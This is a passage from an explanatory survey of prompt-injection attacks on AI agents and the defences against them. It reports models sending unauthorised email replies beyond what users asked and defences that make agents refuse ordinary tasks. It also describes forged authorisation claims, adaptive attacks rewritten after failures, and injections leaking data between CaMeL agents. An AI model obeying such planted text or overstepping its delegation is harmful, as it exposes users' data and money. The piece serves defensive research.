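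A separate behavioural audit in the same document found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. Anthropic mentions this alongside cooperation with misuse by people, so the claims may have come from users rather than planted text. Still, forged permission was the most effective approach in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email experiment, and a model could improve on an injection benchmark while becoming more willing to believe unverified claims of permission.

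Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the previous version, had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan. But on the company's own safety tests for coding and computer use, it ranked between two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog citing the same system card, adaptive attacks on Fable 5 in coding succeeded 0.41% of the time, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts at each scenario. If 0.41% is the rate per attempt, 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success. The real chance could be much lower or higher depending on the scenario, as the tests of Claude Opus 4.6 showed.

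Anthropic released the next version, Fable 5.2, in November 2026. Its system card again covers prompt injection in agents, according to the contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

OpenAI reports robustness, the share of attacks that fail. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites the company's October results for GPT-6 Sol, which were 97.13% for indirect injection and 99.99% for direct attacks on the instruction hierarchy. This means that 2.87% of the indirect attacks succeeded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) treats prompt injection and jailbreaks as separate parts of the company's robustness testing.

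That 2.87% can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.41%, because both the attacks and the tasks differ. In the system card for GPT-5.2, an earlier model, OpenAI described its test as measuring robustness to "known prompt injection attacks". If the newer test works the same way, its result is weak evidence of how well the model resists adaptive attacks.

Developers also have access to many of the attacks that outsiders find. For example, Gray Swan gave each company the competition attacks on its own models to help improve those models. Later models may therefore do better partly because their developers have prepared them for similar attacks.

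### Attacks outside the laboratory

These rates don't measure how often people attack agents in everyday use. Estimating that requires distinguishing between flaws demonstrated in a product, planted text found on real websites or in real mailboxes, and harm to actual users. Planted text proves that someone tried to attack an agent, but an agent may never have read the text or may have ignored it.

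EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot recorded in 2025, is a case of the first kind. As Cross notes, it showed that an indirect injection could extract data without the user doing anything. The product was in commercial use, so the danger is more concrete than in a test with a simulated mailbox. But a vulnerability record describes what an attacker could do, and doesn't establish that anyone lost data.

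Cross also cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. Even if that figure is accurate, multiplying it by a success rate from a competition wouldn't predict losses, because we don't know how many agents encounter a serious attack.

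## Defences, and the argument that no fixed rule is enough

To protect an email assistant, a developer can change the text that reaches the model, the model itself, or what the surrounding software allows the model to do. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted 41 published defences into these groups: 18 work on the text, 7 on the model and 16 on the agent's actions. None of the eight defences they tested combined trustworthiness, usefulness and speed.

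The refund email is a good test for each kind, because its wording is the same whether the approval is genuine or invented.

### Stricter prompts

The easiest defence is to add text to the model's input. A developer can put special markers around outside text, tell the model to treat that text as data, or repeat the user's request after every tool result (known as sandwiching).

Weng and colleagues tried all three against their context-aware attacks, such as the extra charge on the electricity bill. With GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, attacks succeeded 28.8% of the time without a defence, 34.7% with markers and 33.1% with the added instruction. The increases may be due to chance, but neither defence visibly helped. Sandwiching cut the rate to 18.8%, but it used 14 times as many tokens, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 92.5% to 75.0%.

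Dhouib and colleagues found much the same with Gemma-4-12B, a newer open model. On AgentDojo, sandwiching lowered the attack success rate only from 39.5% to 34.1%, and the rate was 43.9% with markers. Sandwiching also reduced the model's score from 57 to 33 on one test of ordinary tool use with no attacker.

Prompts may work better when they state what the agent is allowed to do than when they warn it about outside text, since a warning doesn't help it decide which line of a bill to believe. Stricter instructions were the best single defence in INFUSE, and one sentence about outside contacts stopped two of three models in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's mixed-request test.

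### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate, usually small model that estimates how likely incoming text is to contain an injection. The software then blocks or removes any text that scores too high. When Dhouib and colleagues added the classifier PromptGuard 2 to Gemma, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 39.5% to 16.1%. But the share of user tasks the agent completed under attack also fell, from 64.0% to 42.9%, presumably because the blocked text often contained information the agent needed.

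Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested classifiers on claims of permission, using 4,200 pairs of emails. The emails in each pair have the same business content and differ in one clause. For example, one email includes Olivia Sanchez's claim of authorisation, and its neutral version instead says that an automated reply would be fine. Neither email contains the usual vocabulary of prompt injection.

Two versions of Prompt Guard, a classifier from Meta, scored AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59 at telling emails with the false claim from neutral ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen email with the false claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen neutral one, so guessing would give 0.5.

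This test is somewhat unfair to the classifiers, because Meta had trained them to find a different kind of text. A new classifier could probably learn to recognise claims of permission, but it would then flag honest colleagues as well as impostors, since both may write the same words. The classifiers were also given only the email, but whether the assistant should reply depends on what the user asked for.

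Filters have a similar problem with helpful instructions. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, built 60 tasks that an agent can complete only by following guidance from a third party, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, two of the filters they tested cut task completion to nearly zero.

### Training the model

Developers can instead train the model to resist injections. SecAlign does this with preference training. Each training example contains a task with an injection in its data, one response that does the user's task, and one that obeys the injection. Training makes the model more likely to give the first response.

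Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared SecAlign-70B with Llama-3.3-70B, the 2024 model it is based on. They gave both models the paired emails under two kinds of user request. The table shows how often each model sent a reply, in per cent.

| Model | Summary requested, neutral email | Summary requested, false claim | Reply requested, neutral email | Reply requested, false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
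| Llama-3.3-70B (2024) | 49.8 | 54.0 | 97.3 | 97.7 |
| SecAlign-70B (trained from the 2024 model) | 85.1 | 88.2 | 99.7 | 99.8 |

Any reply was unauthorised when the user wanted only a summary. With the false claim, the safety-trained model replied in 88.2% of cases, compared with 54.0% for the 2024 original. The researchers suggest that SecAlign's training may have targeted the usual wording of injections, or may have been based on the assumption that an agent should never act on outside text. That assumption conflicts with a system prompt that permits some actions.

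The false claim itself made little difference, adding only three or four percentage points for either model. Most of the failure is overreach that also happened with neutral emails, so the table is better evidence of how these models understand delegation than of how they respond to deception. It also covers only one trained model and its predecessor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever fell for these fixed emails.

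In another test, both models had to summarise emails containing 4,300 human-written injections and flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent an email, but the 2024 model flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%, so SecAlign's users would learn of fewer attempted attacks.

Dhouib and colleagues designed RAISED, published in October 2026, to avoid this kind of side effect. They attribute failures like the unfinished password change to one-sided training, which often penalises a model for following text from tools and rarely rewards it for doing so.

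RAISED works in two stages:

1. A frozen copy of the model invents tool-use tasks, many of which require following legitimate guidance from a tool. It solves them, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each possible next token. It also writes injections for some of the tool results.
2. A second copy learns to reproduce those probabilities, both on the clean conversation and on the one with the injections.

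If qᵢ is the frozen model's distribution over the next token at position i of the clean conversation, and p_θ is the distribution of the model in training, the second stage minimises

Σᵢ D_KL(qᵢ ‖ p_θ(· | h′ᵢ)).

Here h′ᵢ is the preceding text, with or without injections, and D_KL measures how far apart two distributions are. The target is always the clean distribution, so the model learns to continue as if the injection weren't there.

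RAISED reduced the attack success rate for Gemma on AgentDojo from 39.5% to 1.0%, while ordinary task completion fell only from 84.5% to 83.5%. SecAlign++, a newer version of SecAlign, was equally secure but completed 77.3% of the tasks. The gap in task completion was wider on Li and colleagues' tasks with helpful instructions, where RAISED completed 60.0% and SecAlign++ 45.6%, compared with 61.7% for the original model.

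These tests used fixed attacks, and the copy that wrote the training injections had no access to the user's request, so the results don't establish how RAISED would handle text tailored to the task or revised after each failure. RAISED also preserves the original model's mistakes along with the rest of its behaviour. A model that answers neutral emails without permission would presumably still do so after this training. Dhouib and colleagues present the method as one layer of protection that doesn't replace access controls.

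### Checking what a decision rests on

ARGUS, Weng and colleagues' own defence, lets the agent read everything but checks the evidence behind any action that would change something. It keeps a graph of what the agent has read and done, with links showing what led to what. When the agent opens a bill, the checks run as follows:

1. A language model divides the bill into passages and labels each one benign or anomalous. A charge justified only by "compliance policy" is anomalous unless the agent has retrieved a policy that supports it.
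2. When the agent proposes a payment, ARGUS traces the amount and the recipient back to the passages they came from.
3. If any of those passages is anomalous, it tests whether the benign passages alone would support the same values.
4. It compares the whole action with limits drawn from the user's request, so that a bill can supply an amount but can't turn a payment into something else.

If a check fails, ARGUS blocks the action and specifies what the agent must verify before trying again. By the same logic, the assistant could not rely on Sanchez's mention of a contracting framework until it had found the framework.

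The table compares ARGUS with other defences that monitor the agent's actions or inputs. All runs used GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. The first three figures in each row are percentages.

| Defence | What it checks | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed | Ordinary tasks with a blocked action | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 28.8 | 92.5 | | 1.00× |
| ToolFilter | Whether the request calls for this tool | 8.8 | 65.0 | 25.0 | 0.81× |
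| InjecGuard | Whether the text looks like an injection | 12.8 | 90.0 | 20.0 | 1.56× |
| MELON | Whether a second, masked run leads to the same tool calls | 1.6 | 65.0 | 35.0 | 1.27× |
| ACE | Whether the call follows a plan based on the request | 11.6 | 80.0 | 12.5 | 1.26× |
| DRIFT | Whether the call and its details follow such a plan | 8.1 | 80.0 | 7.5 | 2.88× |
| ARGUS | Whether benign evidence supports the action | 3.8 | 87.5 | 7.5 | 1.24× |

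ARGUS has the best balance, but it was tested on only 40 ordinary tasks, so the drop from 92.5% to 87.5% is only two tasks. It also didn't help the agent complete the user's tasks during an attack. With the 2024 model, the agent completed 34.1% of attacked tasks under ARGUS and 38.4% without it.

People who knew exactly how ARGUS worked then rewrote the attacks, which raised the success rate against the same 2024 model from 3.8% to 5.9%. The rate for misleading messages passed between agents rose from 2.5% to 15.0%. Each rewrite drew on a record of how the original attack had failed. The researchers tested each rewrite only once, so a more persistent attacker might do better. In the task-tampering benchmark from Amazon, attacks still succeeded 9.8% of the time against an adapted version of ARGUS. Its checks rely on language models, which can make errors when assessing text.

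### Separating control from data

Some defences try not to depend on a model's judgement at all. In the Dual LLM pattern, proposed by the programmer Simon Willison, a privileged model reads only the user's request and other trusted text, and decides which tools to use. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't call tools. CaMeL turns this pattern into a working system, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The privileged model writes a short program, which might fetch some meeting notes, have the quarantined model summarise them and send the summary to a named colleague. The program stores the notes in a variable that the privileged model never reads.

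An instruction hidden in the notes can corrupt the summary, but it can't add a step to the program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity, meaning every run stays within a plan made from trusted information. CaMeL also tracks where each value came from, so a developer can forbid the program to send private data to an outsider.

Information-flow control applies labels to the same end. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system called FIDES at Microsoft that labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and as public or secret. Combined data takes the more restrictive label. If the agent's context contains items with labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, its own label is

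ℓ = ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ,

where ⊔ picks the least restrictive label that covers both. One untrusted email makes the whole context untrusted, and a rule can then forbid the agent to write to outside addresses. Ordinary software applies the rule, so the wording of the email has no effect on it.

A label that spread this easily would soon stop the agent from doing anything. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted text in variables, much as CaMeL does, and lets a quarantined model extract only answers in a fixed format, such as a date. It stopped every attack in AgentDojo when given suitable rules, but with the rules switched off, it and every other design the researchers tested remained open to practical attacks. Its security therefore depends on someone writing the right rules.

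Costa and colleagues also assume that the system prompt and tool descriptions are trustworthy, so their guarantee doesn't cover a misleading system prompt or a malicious tool description.

Separation considerably reduces the number of tasks agents complete. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks that a main agent distributes among specialised agents. It lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle results it hasn't seen.

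In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of the improvement came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded only 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that stronger attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5, and the reason to use CaMeL with such a model is to protect it from attacks that nobody has tried yet.

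In the remaining 0.2%, the guarantee lapses between agents. One agent reads a database that contains planted text. The main agent has the result summarised and includes the summary in its message to a third agent, which handles notifications. That agent treats the message as its user's request, so its privileged model reads the attacker's words as an instruction. The private data leaves the company even though each agent follows CaMeL's rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels, which reduced successful attacks to zero but lowered task completion by another 3.2 points.

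Labels also cause problems in systems with several agents. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated groups of agents in which a sensitive label spreads to every agent that handles the data and is never removed. Task performance suffered less when the agents could communicate directly, because fewer intermediaries picked up the label. Across nine arrangements, the correlation between the density of connections and the loss in performance was −0.96. But even the ideal arrangement couldn't prevent the label from spreading.

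The simulation used no language models, and it counted actions taken under a sensitive label, not actions a rule had blocked. Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems need a controlled way to remove labels. Someone then has to decide what evidence justifies removing one.

### Limits on permissions, and asking the user

A simpler measure is to give the agent fewer tools. If the user wants only a summary, the software can withhold the tool for sending email, and then no message can make the assistant send an email. This doesn't work when the task needs the tool, for example when the user wants the assistant to confirm finalised contracts by email.

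Progent's policies set finer limits on individual tool calls. In Wang and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, Progent almost eliminated attacks that switched the agent to an unauthorised tool. But the agent completed fewer than 30% of its ordinary tasks, and it finished in 79% of the usual time because it often refused early.

The software can also stop before a risky action and ask the user, who knows best what they want. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which users tire of requests and approve them without reading them, and of attackers who deceive the user directly. Of the 41 defences in Wang and colleagues' review, 10 rely on people to write policies or approve steps. The review leaves open how much of this work users are willing to do, or can do well.

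A confirmation prompt protects the user better if it shows the recipient and amount directly from the tool call, because an agent that has accepted a false story may repeat it when it describes the action.

### Good scores from ignoring the context

Many of these defences looked better in earlier tests than they would in use. Wang and colleagues found that some score well "by suppressing contextual inputs", meaning they keep the agent from using outside information at all. Older benchmarks didn't penalise this, because the agent could usually tell what to do from the user's request alone. According to Li and colleagues, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it finds.

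Wang and colleagues therefore wrote tasks in which the agent's next step should depend on the context. An agent might have to take an account number from a file, choose between two actions depending on a result, or follow instructions in a document the user has named. They judged that 34 of the 41 defences can't support such tasks, based on reading how the defences work rather than running them.

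Their experiments showed a matching weakness in security. Defences that check whether a tool is allowed did well against attacks that switched tools, but did little when the planted text changed a value, a condition or a calculation, because the resulting call still used a permitted tool. Some defences were also slow, and one took three times as long as the undefended agent. The experiments used only GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, and Weng and colleagues note that the benchmark was small and that its creators hadn't released it.

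Li and colleagues' larger benchmark supports the main point, though it too used a 2024 model, GPT-4o. The agent completed far fewer of the benchmark's tasks under defences that hold it to an initial plan, including ToolFilter, CaMeL and DRIFT. RAISED barely reduced the number of those tasks that Gemma completed, so a defence against these fixed attacks doesn't have to discard the context.

### Two situations that look the same

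Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that some of this conflict between security and usefulness is unavoidable. The refund email can illustrate their proof, with paying the refund as the action.

1. There is a situation w⁺ in which paying is right, because the department head has approved it.
2. There is another situation w⁻ in which paying is wrong, because an attacker has invented the approval. The attacker can bring this about by changing only what an attacker controls.
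3. The agent observes the same thing in both, so O(w⁺) = O(w⁻). The observation O covers everything available to the agent when it decides, including its memory, earlier messages and the results of any checks.
4. What the agent does depends only on what it observes. It therefore pays with the same probability q in both situations.

The agent carries out the attack in w⁻ with probability q and wrongly refuses in w⁺ with probability 1 − q. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

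Suppose the agent is cautious and q = 0.2. It pays 20% of forged claims and refuses 80% of genuine ones. Lowering q to 0.1 would halve the successful attacks but raise the wrongful refusals to 90%.

The proof gives the two errors equal weight, which a company wouldn't. Imagine 1,000 such emails, of which 10 are forged. At q = 0.2, the agent pays 2 forged claims on average and refuses 792 genuine ones. If a forged payment costs L and a wrongful refusal costs c, the expected total cost is

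10qL + 990(1 − q)c.

This is a straight line in q, so unless there is a tie, the cheapest policy is either to pay every claim or to refuse every claim. Refusing every claim is cheaper if a forged payment costs more than 99 times as much as a wrongful refusal. The theorem implies that the agent must make some errors, but a company can still choose which kind.

### Testing the premises

The fourth premise is hard to reject because it covers even policies that learn, adapt or act at random, since any history they draw on is part of the observation. The phrase "no fixed rule is enough" is therefore slightly misleading, because a flexible rule with the same evidence does no better.

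The third premise is where the argument can fail. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian grant that their theorem doesn't show that such pairs exist in every deployment, and that further checks can remove them:

- Authenticated senders would expose the forged messages from the user that fooled Claude Sonnet 4.6. They wouldn't expose a real colleague who lies, or an attacker who has taken over a real account.
- External records would settle the refund if the agent could look up the approval.
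- Asking the user settles most questions about what the user has permitted. It takes the user's time, and the agent is then no longer fully autonomous.

They reply that an attacker can invent any number of contexts, while each kind of check covers only some of them. But an agent that pays only when the department's records show an approval doesn't have to disprove every story in an email. It only has to check the records, which the email can't change. The reply has more force where no record exists, or where the question calls for judgement, such as whether an important client really will leave if nobody answers today.

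The theorem also doesn't determine what counts as right. A company could decide that only approvals in its finance system are valid. Paying based on an email would then be wrong even if the department head had agreed, so the first premise would no longer hold and refusing would be correct. This policy would shift the burden to department heads, who would have to enter every approval in the system.

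Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also expect indistinguishable cases to become more common as agents grow more autonomous. They argue for this but haven't measured it. More autonomous agents make more decisions without a person to ask, but they could also have better access to records.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) reaches an impossibility result by a different route, for wrappers that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. Suppose that a wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged and is continuous, meaning that it rewrites similar prompts in similar ways. Some prompts lie on the boundary of the safe region, with safe prompts arbitrarily close to them. By continuity, the wrapper must leave these boundary prompts unchanged too, although they are at the limit of what the defender will tolerate. Under a further condition on how quickly the danger rises beyond the boundary, some unsafe prompts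 also get through.

The result doesn't apply to systems that may reject a prompt outright, as many real defences do. It also concerns the geometry of a filter, whereas Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument concerns missing evidence. Checking the department's records would help supply that evidence in the refund example, but it wouldn't change the filter's geometry.

### The case for isolation, and the honest approval

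Supporters of isolation can accept the theorem. If an agent can't tell a genuine approval from a forged one, it has to risk either refusing a genuine approval or acting on a forged one. For payments or private data, a wrongful refusal is usually better, because the employee can ask again, while money sent to a stranger may be impossible to recover.

The protection isolation gives also doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is. When forged messages fooled Claude Sonnet 4.6, the user had asked only for something like a summary. Under CaMeL, a program written from such a request would fetch the mail and summarise it. If the program had no step for sending anything, the attacker could not add one by rewriting the email. A defence that relies on a model's judgement cannot guarantee this. Isolation's drawbacks are also smaller with the stronger models tested so far.

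Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, make the general case that software should enforce a system's boundaries, and that prompts alone shouldn't be trusted to do so. In their design, each connection between parts of the system has a contract that states how much trust, authority, capability and stored information may pass through it. The agent can still receive outside text, because content may cross a connection as long as it stays within the contract. For example, an email may report that someone approved an action, but the system may not treat the email itself as the approval.

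Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that a defence which cuts all dependence on outside content also blocks the approval when it's real. The summary is an easy case because the user never wanted any mail sent. Suppose instead that the user asks the agent to pay whichever refunds the department head has approved. The program then has to choose between a branch that pays and one that doesn't. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that untrusted data can still steer a CaMeL agent from one planned branch to another. If the email's content can determine the branch, a false approval leads to a payment without breaking control-flow integrity. A stricter rule that prevents this would also stop the agent from paying an honest employee whose refund was approved.

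The objection is strong against designs that offer only these two options. But the program could use the email only to find the right entry in the department's records, then pay if the name and amount match. The decision would rest on a trusted source, and the genuine refund would go through. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian themselves suggest something similar, with a model that reasons about what is appropriate and a separate layer that verifies claims. If the approval was only spoken, there is no entry to find, and the agent has to ask the department head or leave the refund unpaid.
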